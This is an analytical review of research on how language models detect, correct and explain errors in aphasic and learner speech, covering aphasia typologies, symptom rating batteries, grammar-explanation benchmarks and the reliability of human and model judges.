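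Bilingual patients can have a different type of aphasia in each language. *Clustering and Switching in Verbal Fluency Across Varying Degrees of Cognitive Control* lists at least eight people whose WAB type differed between their languages. One was a 27-year-old woman who, after a stroke, had anomic aphasia in Spanish, her first language, and Broca's aphasia in her second. A weaker command of the second language before the stroke may explain part of the difference, in which case the type partly measures how well someone had learned the language.

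The types are still useful. Wilson and colleagues call them valuable, and the WAB rules agreed with clinical judgement for all nine of their patients who seemed to have conduction or anomic aphasia. *Data-Driven, Visual Framework for the Characterization of Aphasias* (Fan, Gorno-Tempini and colleagues, 2020) found that a standard battery picked out clinical clusters among 330 patients whose aphasia had followed a stroke, brain surgery or a degenerative disease. A therapist who reads "Broca's aphasia" in a patient's notes quickly knows roughly what to expect, even though the label is often inexact.

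The types can also be detected in text, if there is enough of it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained mainly on transcripts from AphasiaBank, a large shared database of speech from people with and without aphasia. The speakers had retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The classifier correctly labeled 83.3% of the transcripts held back for testing. However, it treated conduction and anomic aphasia as one class, because the WAB separates them by a repetition test and they are hard to tell apart from free speech. A single corrected sentence is therefore too little text to distinguish these two of the four common types, since even a full retelling of Cinderella is not enough.

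### Rating symptoms separately

The main alternative to classifying aphasia by type is to record each symptom. *Auditory-perceptual rating of connected speech in aphasia* (2019) presents a system for this called APROCSA. Raters watch a recording of a few minutes of speech and score 27 features, such as missing function words or slurred speech, on a five-point scale.

The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of features that tend to rise and fall together. Four groups accounted for 79% of the variation between patients. People with the same aphasia type had very different scores on these groups. In a 2024 brain study, Casilio and colleagues connected each group with stages of speaking, which correspond to the processing levels as follows.

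| Group | Typical signs | Likely processing level |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphasia | Wrong words and sounds, often self-corrected | Word choice or sounds |
| Logopenia | Few words, slow speech, abandoned sentences | Word choice or sounds |
| Agrammatism | Short sentences, missing function words and endings | Grammar |
| Motor speech | Distorted, effortful articulation | Articulation |

The first two groups, paraphasia and logopenia, involve the same levels. In paraphasia the speaker produces a competing word or sound, while in logopenia the speaker can't retrieve the right one, or perhaps notices an error before saying it and holds it back. So even a correct list of symptoms doesn't establish the source of a wrong word, and Casilio and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about what causes agrammatism.

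### The Text Aphasia Battery

APROCSA requires a recording, but a language model usually receives text. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, November 2025) presents a text-only test adapted from Wilson and colleagues' Quick Aphasia Battery. The test has four subtests of five items each. Roll, Kries and colleagues designed it for language models, including deliberately damaged ones, and warn against using it to diagnose people.

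- Connected text: the model answers prompts such as "Tell me about your first job" in three to five sentences.
- Word comprehension: it picks one of six words. For "Which item is usually worn on the feet?" the options include both "boot" and "boat".
- Sentence comprehension: it answers yes or no to questions such as "Are babies watched by babysitters?"
- Repetition: it copies words and sentences exactly, from "house" to "The ambitious journalist discovered where we'd be going."

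Raters or a program can score the last three by checking the answers. Connected text requires judgement, so a rater marks each of 19 symptoms, taken from APROCSA, as present or absent.

| Group | Symptoms | Example of one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Anomia (word-finding trouble), semantic paraphasias, phonemic paraphasias, neologisms | "I need coffah in the morning." |
| Amount of content | Empty speech, short and simplified utterances | "You know, stuff and things." |
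| Grammar | Missing endings, missing function words, paragrammatism (misused grammar) | "I going store." |
| Disfluency | Abandoned utterances, false starts, retracing, repeated attempts at a word | "I want to have a ca cat" |
| Repetition | Perseverations, stock phrases | "The ball, the ball, the ball" |
| Coherence | Jargon, unclear meaning, off-topic remarks | "Flimby gorp snizz and blah." |
| Overall | Communication impairment | |

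Some of these definitions are too loose for grading explanations of single errors. The list defines a semantic paraphasia as any content word used in place of another, whether or not the two are related. "Mat" for "cat" would qualify and could also be a phonemic paraphasia, so the list loses the distinction between errors of meaning and errors of sound that picture-naming researchers work hard to establish. The battery's example of a missing ending is "I go to store", but the most obvious omission is the function word "the", so two careful raters could easily mark the sentence differently.

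Roll and colleagues tested the scoring on 561 English texts, 306 from people with aphasia in AphasiaBank and 255 from damaged language models. Five speech-language pathologists rated the texts, with two or three rating each of 82 texts and one rating each of the other 479. The researchers treated the majority vote on the 82 texts as correct and compared it with the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. Gemini had received a definition and an example of every symptom, plus two fully rated transcripts.

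Average agreement depended heavily on how it was calculated. Some symptoms never occurred in the 82 texts. Gemini never marked them either, so it received a perfect kappa of 1 for each, while the human raters' kappa was undefined or counted as 0. A plain average over all symptoms gave 0.794 for Gemini and 0.061 for the humans, which is clearly an artefact. The study therefore weighted each symptom by how often it occurred, which gave a kappa of 0.286 between human experts and 0.255 between Gemini and the majority vote. Leaving out the symptoms that never occurred, without weighting the rest, gave 0.215 for the humans and 0.381 for Gemini.

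Roll and colleagues describe the weighted results as comparable. That is fair, but the comparison somewhat favours Gemini, because a majority vote should contain fewer mistakes than one expert's ratings.

### What the low agreement means for grading explanations

A kappa of 0.286 is low. Suppose two raters each find a symptom in 34% of texts, which is how often perseverations occurred. They would agree on 55% of texts by chance, and a kappa of 0.286 means they agree on 68%. When one marks the symptom, the other marks it only about half the time.

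This limits the score that even a perfect model could achieve. If two experts are equally accurate, make their mistakes independently and mark a symptom as often as it really occurs, then

kappa(expert, expert) = kappa(expert, truth)²

so that kappa(expert, truth) = √0.286, or about 0.53. A model that identified every symptom correctly would score about 0.53 against one expert's ratings. The figure is rough, since 0.286 is an average over symptoms and real experts probably share some misconceptions, but a grader who expected a score near 1 would fail a flawless model. Shared misconceptions would also reward a model for copying them.

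The experts' disagreement may have more to do with the task than with the symptoms. Roll and colleagues point out that the raters could not hear intonation or see gestures, and suggest more context, clearer guidelines and a training phase. In the 2019 APROCSA study, researchers and student clinicians rated most features from recordings with good to excellent reliability, although they used a five-point scale and the study measured reliability with a different statistic. *A Clinical Training Program for Auditory-Perceptual Rating of Connected Speech in Aphasia* (Casilio, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians agreed more closely with an expert consensus after a short training course.

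TalkBank's *APROCSA Corpus* is better material for an answer key. It contains recordings of 21 people with aphasia, along with symptom ratings that experts settled by discussion. However, each rating applies to a whole speech sample, so someone would still have to label the individual sentences.

### An answer key for one corrected sentence

Single errors are the best standard of comparison when the target word is known. Trained scorers of picture naming reached a kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.286 for symptoms in text. For "The mat meows", the standard could record that the target was "cat", that "mat" is a formal error, and how likely the error is to have arisen at each processing level, given the speaker's other errors. Spontaneous speech is harder to use because the target is often uncertain. Gemini labelled the meaning unclear in 45.2% of the 6,000 AphasiaBank texts scored in Roll and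 colleagues' 2026 study.

Symptoms can serve as a partial answer key. Missing function words are visible in a single sentence, so a grader could fairly mark a model down for overlooking them, whereas symptoms such as perseveration usually require a longer sample. The key would have to allow several symptoms per sentence and come from several trained raters. But "function words are missing" is close to a rule explanation, because it describes what is wrong with the sentence without identifying the cause. Healthy people also drop words, for example in text messages, and Wilson and colleagues' scoring rules allow for occasional slips by unimpaired speakers.

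An aphasia type can't be used to check an explanation of a single sentence, because the type depends on the results of comprehension and repetition tests, which the sentence doesn't provide. Even among the 306 AphasiaBank texts in the validation set, Roll and colleagues found only 50 whose symptoms matched the template for a classical type. A model that explains "book book two table" by saying the writer has Broca's aphasia may be right about the writer, but it hasn't identified what went wrong in the sentence.

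## Scoring a model's explanation of a correction

Grading a model's explanations requires matching each explanation to an error and deciding what counts as a correct explanation. Researchers who build grammar correctors, mostly for language learners, have developed methods for both, and recent models do well on them. On an Arabic test from 2026, the two best models chose exactly the experts' explanation for more than 80% of the faulty words. But these methods grade rule explanations, so a model can get full marks without showing that it knows how an error arose.

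### From two sentences to a list of edits

Suppose a patient says "The mat meow" and a model corrects this to "The cat meows". A program aligns the two sentences and lists the differences, which are called edits. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *EXCGEC*, a test set for explained corrections of Chinese, record the position and wording of each edit in both sentences. The example has two edits:

- word 2: "mat" becomes "cat"
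- word 3: "meow" becomes "meows"

The model then explains each edit separately. Ye and colleagues prefer this to one explanation per sentence, which tends to become vague or confusing when the sentence has several errors.

Models explain corrections much less well without a list of the edits. Song, Krishna and colleagues (2024) introduced grammar error explanation as a task in *GEE!*. They gave GPT-4 a faulty sentence and its correction, and it explained only 60.2% of the errors. When they also gave it a list of edits, extracted in a separate step, human raters judged 93.9% of its explanations correct for German and 98.0% for Chinese. Ye and colleagues found a similar gap with a much smaller model. Given the reference correction and a list of edits, it missed 0.4% of the errors and named the right error type for 82% of the edits it matched. Without the list, it missed 54% of the errors, and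 its accuracy on error types fell to 43%.

The extraction step can also lose errors. To avoid fragments, Ye and colleagues merge edits that are less than two characters apart, and they give each merged edit a single error type. A similar rule for English could merge the edits to "mat meow" into one, leaving either the wrong noun or the missing ending unlabelled.

### Four separate scores

An explained correction can be right in some respects and wrong in others, so it needs several scores. The table lists these scores for the second edit, "meow" to "meows".

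| Score | What earns full marks |
|---|---|
| Edit | "meows", or another repair that is equally good |
| Error type | Subject-verb agreement |
| Evidence words | The singular subject, which is "mat" in the faulty sentence |
| Free text | A true statement of the rule that covers everything relevant |

Programs usually score edits against a reference correction. Precision (P) is the share of the model's edits that are in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference edits that the model made. The usual summary gives more weight to precision:

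F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

This score can penalize valid corrections because they differ from the reference. If the reference contains "The cat meows", a model that corrects "The dog meows" to "The dog barks" gets no credit. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 73.76% of GPT-4o's corrections that differed from the reference were equally valid or better.

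Human raters can accept such alternatives. In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), raters compared models' corrections of twenty learner sentences with reference corrections and agreed on more than 90% of their judgements before discussion. If most corrections were good, much of that agreement could be due to chance. Two raters who each accept 90% of the corrections would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only 0.44.

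### EXPECT and EXCGEC

Fei, Cui and colleagues (2023) introduced scores for error types and evidence words in *Enhancing Grammatical Error Correction Systems with Explanations*. Their dataset, EXPECT, contains 21,017 English corrections, mostly of sentences from essays. In one example, "I enjoy study accounting", "study" should be "studying". The evidence word is "enjoy", because it requires the -ing form. A learner might point to "accounting" instead, since it also ends in -ing.

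Even people find this task fairly hard. Three researchers who labelled the test set chose the right error type for 87% of the sentences on average, but got both the type and the exact evidence words right for only 69%. The best model had an F0.5 of 0.71 on evidence words, against 0.77 for the researchers. F0.5 is a rough guide to the quality of an explanation, since its correlation with human judgements was only 0.47.

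EXPECT sorts errors into three cognitive levels from a theory of second-language learning. Single-word errors, such as misspellings, often come from misremembering. Inter-word errors, such as a wrong preposition, usually come from misunderstanding the language. Discourse errors, such as a wrong tense, involve the whole context. The levels rank what a learner has to master, not the stages of producing a sentence. The inter-word level includes both subject-verb agreement and collocation (which words go together), so it combines grammar with word choice. The annotators saw only the sentences, so a single-word label is not evidence that the writer misremembered anything.

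Free-text explanations need a reference too, and researchers have often had models write it. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain the corrections of 10,000 Chinese sentences and hired twelve postgraduates in Chinese linguistics to remove the bad results. They removed about 18%, leaving 8,216 sentences. *RE²* (2025) reports that only 71% of GPT-4o's explanations of Chinese corrections were accurate when the prompt contained one worked example. It then adds rough explanations from school exams to the prompt to improve the quality. Both models are old, so these error rates are better evidence about the datasets than about current models.

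A model can also have a good average score on its explanations while leaving many errors unexplained. Ye and colleagues score an explanation only if its edit overlaps with a reference edit. One model they trained, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek, named the right error type for 61% of its matching edits, about the same as the other models. But it missed 85% of the errors, so it corrected and correctly labelled only about 9% of them.

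Chat models that corrected the sentence first named the right error type for 58 to 62% of their matching edits, compared with 19 to 24% for those that explained first. But an explanation written after the correction can't have caused it, so the order that scored better is also the one in which a self-explanation is more likely to be a rationalisation.

### ArabiGEE

In *ArabiGEE*, Elhady, Kallas and colleagues (2026) avoid grading free text by having the model choose explanations from a fixed menu. The model chooses an error type, a correction type and an explanation type, which together lead to a fixed sentence for the learner. The menu has 28 error types, 177 correction types and 374 explanation types across lexical, orthographic (spelling), morphological (word forms) and syntactic dimensions.

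Some errors need paths from several dimensions. For example, in an Arabic sentence meaning "Their friends came", the writer has misspelled the word for "their friends". The word contains a hamza, the sign for a glottal stop, which is written on different letters depending on the surrounding vowels. The writer chose the letter for an i sound, but the correct word has a u sound.

| Dimension | Error type | Correction type | Explanation type |
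|---|---|---|---|
| Orthography | Hamza | Middle waw | Hamza with damma |
| Morphology | Case marker | Damma | Broken plural nominative |
| Syntax | Case | Nominative | Assign subject |

The hamza belongs on the letter waw because its vowel is damma, the short u. The vowel is u because the word is in the nominative case, and it is nominative because it is the subject of "came". (A broken plural is one that changes the inside of the word.)

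The researchers applied the menu to 1,000 pairs of faulty and corrected words taken from online comments and essays by native speakers and learners. The pairs contained 1,232 separate errors, and 17% of these needed paths from two dimensions. None needed three, so the example above is unusually complex. The two annotators, who had also designed the menu, independently chose identical explanations for 78.7% of the word pairs and settled the rest together.

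A word can contain several errors, and a model may list them in any order. A program therefore pairs the model's explanations with the reference explanations in the way that gives the highest total similarity. The similarity of a reference explanation g and a predicted explanation h is

S(g, h) = (1/3) × Σ L(g, h, d)

The sum runs over the dimensions d, and L is the number of steps, from 0 to 3, that the two paths share before they diverge. Suppose a model correctly gives the whole orthographic path in the example and the first two steps of the morphological path, but leaves out syntax. The similarity is (3 + 2 + 0) / 3, or about 1.67 out of 3. This partial credit only determines which explanations to compare. For full accuracy, every explanation for the word has to match the reference exactly.

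Elhady and colleagues tested seven models with three versions of the input, all of which included the faulty word and its correction. The full version also contained the faulty and corrected sentences, the second left out the corrected sentence, and the third removed the punctuation. The table shows the percentage of word pairs that each model explained exactly right.

| Model | Full input | No corrected sentence | No punctuation |
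|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 69.1 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 56.2 | 57.0 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.1 | 51.9 | 53.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21.1 | 21.9 | 23.1 |
| Fanar 2 27B | 9.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 |

Scores differ much more between models than between inputs. For most models, following the format was not the main difficulty. More than 99% of Qwen's explanations followed the menu's rules, for example, but it explained only 56% of the words correctly. Fanar, a model built for Arabic, received a shorter prompt without the menu's examples, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

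Gemini and GPT-5.5 matched the reference more often than the annotators had matched each other, but this doesn't show that the models are better than experts. The annotators identified the separate errors without a settled key, whereas the models were graded against the key the annotators agreed on after discussion. The prompt also contained rules for doubtful cases, such as treating swapped letters as a spelling error.

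Removing the corrected sentence reduced performance most where the reason for a correction lies outside the word. For errors that need both a morphological and a syntactic path, GPT-5.5's recall fell from 91.3% to 83.9%. In 11 of the 12 cases where Gemini chose a wrong syntactic path, it got the error type and correction type right and only the final reason wrong. This suggests that a model can identify what to change, and roughly why, while giving the wrong specific reason. However, twelve cases are few, and the annotators also agreed less on syntactic reasons than on syntactic error types.

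### Fixed labels and free text

Fixed labels make scoring easy and repeatable. Elhady and colleagues argue that counting shared words, the alternative, can't establish whether an explanation is right. "The verb needs an ending because the subject is singular" and "The verb needs an ending because the subject is plural" share nine of their ten words, but only the first is true of "The cat meow".

Labels also make the task easier, because a model only has to recognise the right explanation in a list. They exclude any explanation the designers did not foresee, as well as the hedges that a good source explanation often needs, such as "probably a slip". Free text allows these, and some recent test sets still use it. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes one of them, Nahw-Passage, as a test of detecting, correcting and explaining 511 errors in Arabic passages.

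A design can combine fixed labels with free-text explanations. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes a system that tracks the grammar of English learners on the tutoring platform Preply. The model labels each piece of a learner's sentence with one of 34 grammar concepts, marks the exact words and classifies the use as correct or incorrect. If the use is incorrect, the model adds a free-text explanation. The researchers score the labels automatically and the explanations separately.

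The scores fall as the criteria become stricter. On a sample of ordinary lessons, GPT-5.6 Sol found 89.7% of the concepts, but only 81.4% with the exact words and 76.0% with the right verdict as well. The small model that Preply uses did better, at 94.4%, 89.4% and 85.2%. But most of these cases were correct uses of grammar, and the small model got all three parts right for only 55.6% of the learners' errors.

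### Human raters and model judges

People can grade free-text explanations consistently when they have a reference. In Ye and colleagues' study, two annotators scored explanations from six models from 0 to 100, using explanations by GPT-4 as the reference, and their scores correlated at 0.99. Word-overlap measures correlated with the human scores at 0.92 to 0.95. However, the reported rank correlations are all values that six data points can produce, so the comparison was apparently between the average scores of the six models. Word overlap may therefore be good enough for ranking models, but this is not evidence that it can be used to distinguish true explanations from false ones.

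In *GMEG-EXP* (2024), which compares explanations by people and by models, raters preferred the human ones more strongly as the number of edits in a sentence grew, and the preference also varied with the type of error. A test that uses only sentences with a single error could therefore make models look closer to human explainers than they are.

Because human rating is slow, researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. Celikik and colleagues found that this can bias the results. GPT-5.5 accepted 99.1% of the explanations by GPT-5.4, a model from the same developer, but only 94.9% and 93.9% of those by two small models that the researchers had trained. After one person audited the verdicts and a second resolved disagreements, the acceptance rate was about 95% for all three models, with no significant difference. Without the audit, the study would have wrongly ranked GPT-5.4 above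 the two small models.

Using several judges doesn't remove the problem. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), three small models rated feedback on student essays for understandable language, accuracy and helpfulness. Of their disagreements, 95% were about accuracy or helpfulness, the two criteria that matter most for explanations. There were too many disputed comments to check by hand, so the researchers studied 200 of them and wrote instructions for a fourth model to decide the rest.

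Judges are even less reliable when they have to work out what went wrong. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, gave models 297 faulty outputs from tasks such as translation and question answering, and asked for the main problem in each. GPT-4o's answer matched a human annotator's in 66.3% of cases, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet deciding what counted as a match. In a check of 50 such decisions, strong commercial models agreed with a human 85 to 90% of the time.

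The second judge's mistakes affect the result. If it is right with probability a, whether or not the answers really match, then the measured match rate m and the true rate t are related by

m = a × t + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

With m = 0.663, t is about 0.73 if a = 0.85 and about 0.70 if a = 0.90. The true rate could be outside this range, because 50 examples give only a rough estimate of a and the judge may make one kind of mistake more often than the other.

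The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models with five types of prompt. The stronger models agreed well with human labels, but the best prompt depended on the model. The tasks mostly involved harmful content, and one person supplied the labels, so the result is only indirect evidence about judging grammar explanations. A study of explanations would have to check its own judge against several trained people.

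### One correct rule, several possible sources

Suppose someone says "The cat meow" and a model corrects it to "The cat meows". The model labels the error as subject-verb agreement, cites "cat" as the evidence and writes, "The subject is singular, so the verb needs the ending -s." The model gets full marks on all four scores.

The model's explanation is equally true of three possible speakers. The speaker could have agrammatism and have lost the ending at the level of grammar. She could have a motor speech disorder and have planned the ending correctly but failed to articulate it. Or she could be a learner who doesn't know the rule, in which case no stage of her processing has failed.

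Suppose the model's explanation also includes the sentence "The speaker's grammatical processing failed." This would be true of the first speaker and false of the other two, but the edit, the error type and the evidence words would be the same for all three. A grader of the free text could not check this claim either. In the Preply study, for example, GPT-5.5 received the learner's words, the marked part, a reference correction and a definition of the grammar concept, which are enough to check a rule but not a diagnosis.

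This is easy to overlook because labels such as "subject-verb agreement" name points of grammar, so a correct label can look like a correct diagnosis of a grammatical failure. In the ArabiGEE example, the explanation involves spelling, word form and syntax because all three determine the correct spelling. The writer may have known that "their friends" was the subject and forgotten only where to put the hamza. Ye and colleagues' categories come closer to naming the source of an error, since they include confusion between characters that sound alike and between characters that look alike. But a resemblance between two characters shows only that the writer could have confused them.

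High scores on these tests therefore can't establish that a model has identified the right processing level.

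## How well language models identify and classify aphasic errors

Research on grammar explanations has mostly used errors by language learners, but several studies have tested models on speech by people with aphasia. These studies cover three tasks that a good source explanation depends on. Given "The mat meows", a model has to detect that "mat" is wrong, identify "cat" as the intended word, and label the error as formal. The label depends on the intended word, because "mat" would be a semantic error if the speaker had meant "rug". The studies used small open models or models that developers have since replaced, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

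### Finding the error

*Beyond Binary* (Perez, Sampath and colleagues, 2024) used about three hours of recordings in which people with aphasia read scripts aloud. The researchers gave GPT-4 instructions, one example and transcripts from a speech recogniser. They compared it with a speech model they had trained to transcribe the recordings and label errors in the same pass. They also gave GPT-4 transcripts made by people. The scores measure how far a system's error labels are from the true ones, so lower is better.

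| Error | GPT-4, machine transcripts | Trained speech model | GPT-4, human transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Sound errors | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Neologisms | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Semantic errors | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| All types together | 1.88 | 1.51 | 1.38 |

The study's main result, that the speech model beat GPT-4, holds only when GPT-4 works from machine transcripts, which had a word error rate of 38.6%. With human transcripts, GPT-4 had the best score in every row. But a human transcriber has already done some of the error identification, since someone who writes "fekts" for a speaker's attempt at "affects" has heard that the word came out wrong.

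Missing grammar is harder to locate because there may be no wrong word to point to. In *Evaluating the utility of large language models*, Cong, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed models five consecutive utterances from AphasiaBank and asked whether a marked one, such as "mother not happy", was agrammatic. Clinicians' annotations served as the correct answers. The test set contained 37 agrammatic utterances and 37 others.

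Without special training, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 0.41 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 0.39. These scores are averages over the two possible answers, so random guessing would give about 0.50 and always choosing the same answer would give 0.33. Both models did worse than random guessing, probably because they chose one answer far too often.

A logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, scored 0.69 using little more than the frequencies of word pairs. It had an advantage because it had trained on 672 similar examples and the language models had not. But it also scored highest on artificial utterances after all three had trained on such utterances, with 0.76 against 0.65 for Llama and 0.51 for Gemini. Detecting agrammatism at this level evidently doesn't require a theory of how speakers build sentences, since word-pair frequencies contain no such theory.

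Llama did much better on the study's other task, reaching 0.89 after training, compared with 0.70 for the logistic regression. The labels for that task recorded whether GPT-2 assigned an utterance an unusually low probability. Llama had therefore learned to predict another language model's scores, which may or may not match what a clinician would call an error.

People also find short excerpts difficult. Twelve raters, half of them with clinical experience, recognised 65% of the agrammatic utterances and 79% of the others, which corresponds to an F1 of about 0.72 on the same scale. Their kappa was 0.33. Half of the excerpts were imitations by GPT-4o-mini, so these results are only a rough guide to how well people judge real speech. The raters could hardly tell the imitations from real utterances, correctly identifying 58% of the real ones and 50% of the imitations.

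A model that writes a convincing imitation of an agrammatic sentence can also supply the intended sentence, so these imitations would work for testing corrections. They can't be used to test explanations of an error's source, because no speaker failed to build the sentence and so there is no correct answer about which level of language production went wrong.

### Recovering the target

Salem, Gale and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Intended Target Identification for Paraphasias in Discourse*, started with 3,119 word errors by people with aphasia who were retelling the story of Cinderella. For each error, three trained assistants watched the recording and wrote down the word they thought the speaker had meant, and a speech-language pathologist settled disagreements. The team could identify a target for 80% of the errors, and the raters' average agreement on those was only 77%.

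The researchers then trained BigBird, a model designed to fill in blanks in long texts, on the retellings. They replaced one error at a time with a blank, corrected the speaker's other errors and gave the model the whole retelling. Its first guess matched the agreed target 50.7% of the time, up from 25.5% before this training. The target was among its first five guesses 69.5% of the time.

The model tended to do worse on the words that the raters also found difficult. Its first guess was right for 64% of the errors on which all the raters agreed and for 38% of the rest. Some of its success came from the predictable vocabulary of the Cinderella story. Five words, including "prince" and "slipper", made up 29% of the targets. The model guessed "Cinderella" correctly 182 times, but it was also the model's first guess 125 times when the speaker had meant something else. The model would probably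 do worse in open conversation, where no single story limits the likely words.

Language models can't always recover a missing word from context alone, even in normal speech. Salem and colleagues removed random content words from retellings by people without aphasia, so the right answers were known. A version of BigBird trained on such retellings recovered 58% of the missing words.

In *Reconstructing impaired language using generative AI for people with aphasia*, Adikari, Alahakoon and colleagues (2025) studied freer conversation, using 1,982 utterances from 180 people answering open questions on topics such as their stroke and recovery. They replaced each wrong word with an error marker and asked GPT-4o to reconstruct the utterance. The prompt included examples of each type of error, and the model could draw on the previous six utterances.

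The reported accuracy is 80%, but this is not the share of utterances that GPT-4o put right. It is the average cosine similarity between its output and the reference sentence:

similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A and B are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the two sentences. Most words in an utterance are usually correct, so a model can score well by copying them, even if it gets the missing word wrong. The study's examples show how misleading a high score can be.

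| Reference | Model's output | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| I feel tired now | I feel fine now | 0.89 |
| I don't feel good | I feel good | 0.88 |
| I'm ready to eat | I'm ready to eat | 0.92 |

An output that reverses the speaker's meaning scores almost as high as one that is exactly right. Identical sentences should score 1, so the 0.92 in the last row is puzzling. A simple corrector with hand-written rules scored an estimated 5 to 13 percentage points below GPT-4o, which also suggests that copied words account for much of the 80%. The 80% can't be compared with Salem and colleagues' 50.7%, which counts only exact matches on the missing word.

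Two speech pathologists rated 40 of the reconstructions on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average scores were 4.4 for correctness and about 4.0 for preserving the meaning. They agreed only weakly (kappa was about 0.3 on each criterion), so the ratings suggest that the reconstructions were mostly good but don't support a more precise conclusion.

Adikari and colleagues found that sound errors, semantic errors and neologisms had statistically significant effects on similarity, while wrong word endings and interruptions within a word did not. They report test statistics but not effect sizes, so their results don't establish which type of error affected similarity most.

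Sound errors may be hard because people who make many of them also leave less usable context around them. This is likelier than the study's explanation, that the errors look like unusual misspellings, because GPT-4o received a marker in place of the misspelled word. Average similarity was 0.89 for conduction aphasia, 0.86 for anomic aphasia, about 0.82 for both Broca's and Wernicke's, and 0.75 for global aphasia, the most severe type.

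*Development and Qualitative Evaluation of R-Speak* (Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app, still in development, that turns aphasic speech into clear sentences. The researchers took 30 questions and answers from AphasiaBank, had several open models interpret the answers, and voted on the best interpretation of each. Mixtral won the vote, but the vote only ranks the models and doesn't measure how often even Mixtral interpreted the answers correctly.

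Because Mixtral was slow, the team also tested 12 smaller models on 30 dialogues, with ten attempts at each dialogue. Another model, Qwen3 8B, judged the outputs, scoring them from 0 to 1 for relevance, completeness and the absence of invented content. The best small model, Qwen2.5 3B, averaged 0.81, close to Mixtral's 0.84, while the smallest scored 0.55. The judge and the best small model are both Qwen models, and Celikik and colleagues found that a judge can give higher scores to models from its own developer. Qwen2.5 3B's narrow lead over the next-best small models is therefore weak evidence that it is better, but the smallest model probably did perform poorly.

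Al-Tamimi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm their reference interpretations, because they didn't know the speakers and didn't have the wider conversation around each exchange. The app has better evidence of what a speaker meant, because its users can accept or edit a suggested sentence, but this works only if they can judge the suggestion. A therapist in the study's focus group raised this concern, which applies especially to people with Wernicke's aphasia, who often don't notice their own errors.

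### Naming the type of error

In Perez and colleagues' study, better transcripts improved GPT-4's detection of errors more than its classification of them. Human transcripts improved its score for finding any error by 63% and its score across the separate error types by 27%.

Semantic errors have the best scores in the table above because they are rare. They made up about 3% of the data, so a system that never reported one would seldom be far off. Every system did poorly at identifying which utterances contained a semantic error. These errors can't be recognised from the word alone, since "bed" is an error only if the speaker meant something else, such as "desk". The speakers were reading from scripts that showed the intended words, so Perez and colleagues suggest giving future models the script. The intended word is also known in picture naming, which helps to explain why ParAlg can classify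 naming errors fairly well.

The labels in this study are also too coarse to identify the source of an error. Perez and colleagues used AphasiaBank's main code for sound errors, which covers both "dat" and "mat" for "cat". Only its subcodes separate them, so even a system with a perfect score would not have distinguished an error in assembling sounds from one that might have been a wrong choice of word.

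For longer samples, the closest evidence comes from the Text Aphasia Battery, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well as the experts. The labels described whole texts, though, so they provide little evidence about single errors.

Karasimos, Efstratiadou and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Corpus-Based Teaching*, give accuracy figures of 62% for neologisms, 71% for phonemic paraphasias (sound errors) and 68% for agrammatic structures. The figures appear in a discussion of limitations, and the researchers describe no experiment that produced them. One of the two works they cite there is about sorting texts by genre. The figures therefore shouldn't be used as measurements of how well models classify aphasic errors.

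### How automatic repair removes evidence

Classifying an error requires a record of what the speaker actually said, but speech recognition software can replace the speaker's words before anyone classifies them. The software selects words that fit both the sound and the context. If it was trained mostly on unimpaired speech, it may write "cat" when a patient says "dat". A language model could then correctly find no error in the transcript, even though the patient made one. The software could also write "that", which would make a sound error look like a grammatical one.

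Perez and colleagues' results are consistent with this kind of loss, although their recogniser also made ordinary mistakes and the study doesn't separate the two. Labelling errors while the sound is still available may partly remedy the loss. Their speech model does this, and on neologisms it did almost as well as GPT-4 with human transcripts (0.45 against 0.44).

Text models can also remove evidence of errors. Karasimos and colleagues warn, without data, that a model may correct agrammatic speech when asked to analyse it. In a related example from Adikari and colleagues, a model shortened "follow up with a a a a comment" to "follow up with a comment" and joined the speaker's fragments into one smooth sentence. The result was fluent, but the model wrongly supplied "books" and "notes" for the missing words "paragraph" and "sentence".

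Removing the repetitions is reasonable in a communication aid. Adikari and colleagues accept that hesitations and repetitions can carry meaning, but argue that being understood quickly matters more to people whose speech often breaks down. In diagnosis, however, the repetitions are themselves symptoms, and the Text Aphasia Battery lists several kinds.

Repair can also make different errors indistinguishable. "The dat meows", "The mat meows" and "The dog meows" may all become "The cat meows", which removes the clues to their different sources. A model that explains its correction and anyone who grades the explanation therefore both need the literal transcript, including the nonwords.

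### Recovering a target without explaining the error

BigBird's input did not include the speaker's erroneous word, so the model could not distinguish between "pints", "king" and a string of nonsense said in place of "prince". It still identified half of the targets correctly. Its success can't have depended on an account of why the errors occurred.

A model that does receive the wrong word can combine it with the context:

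P(target | context, response) ∝ P(target | context) × P(response | target)

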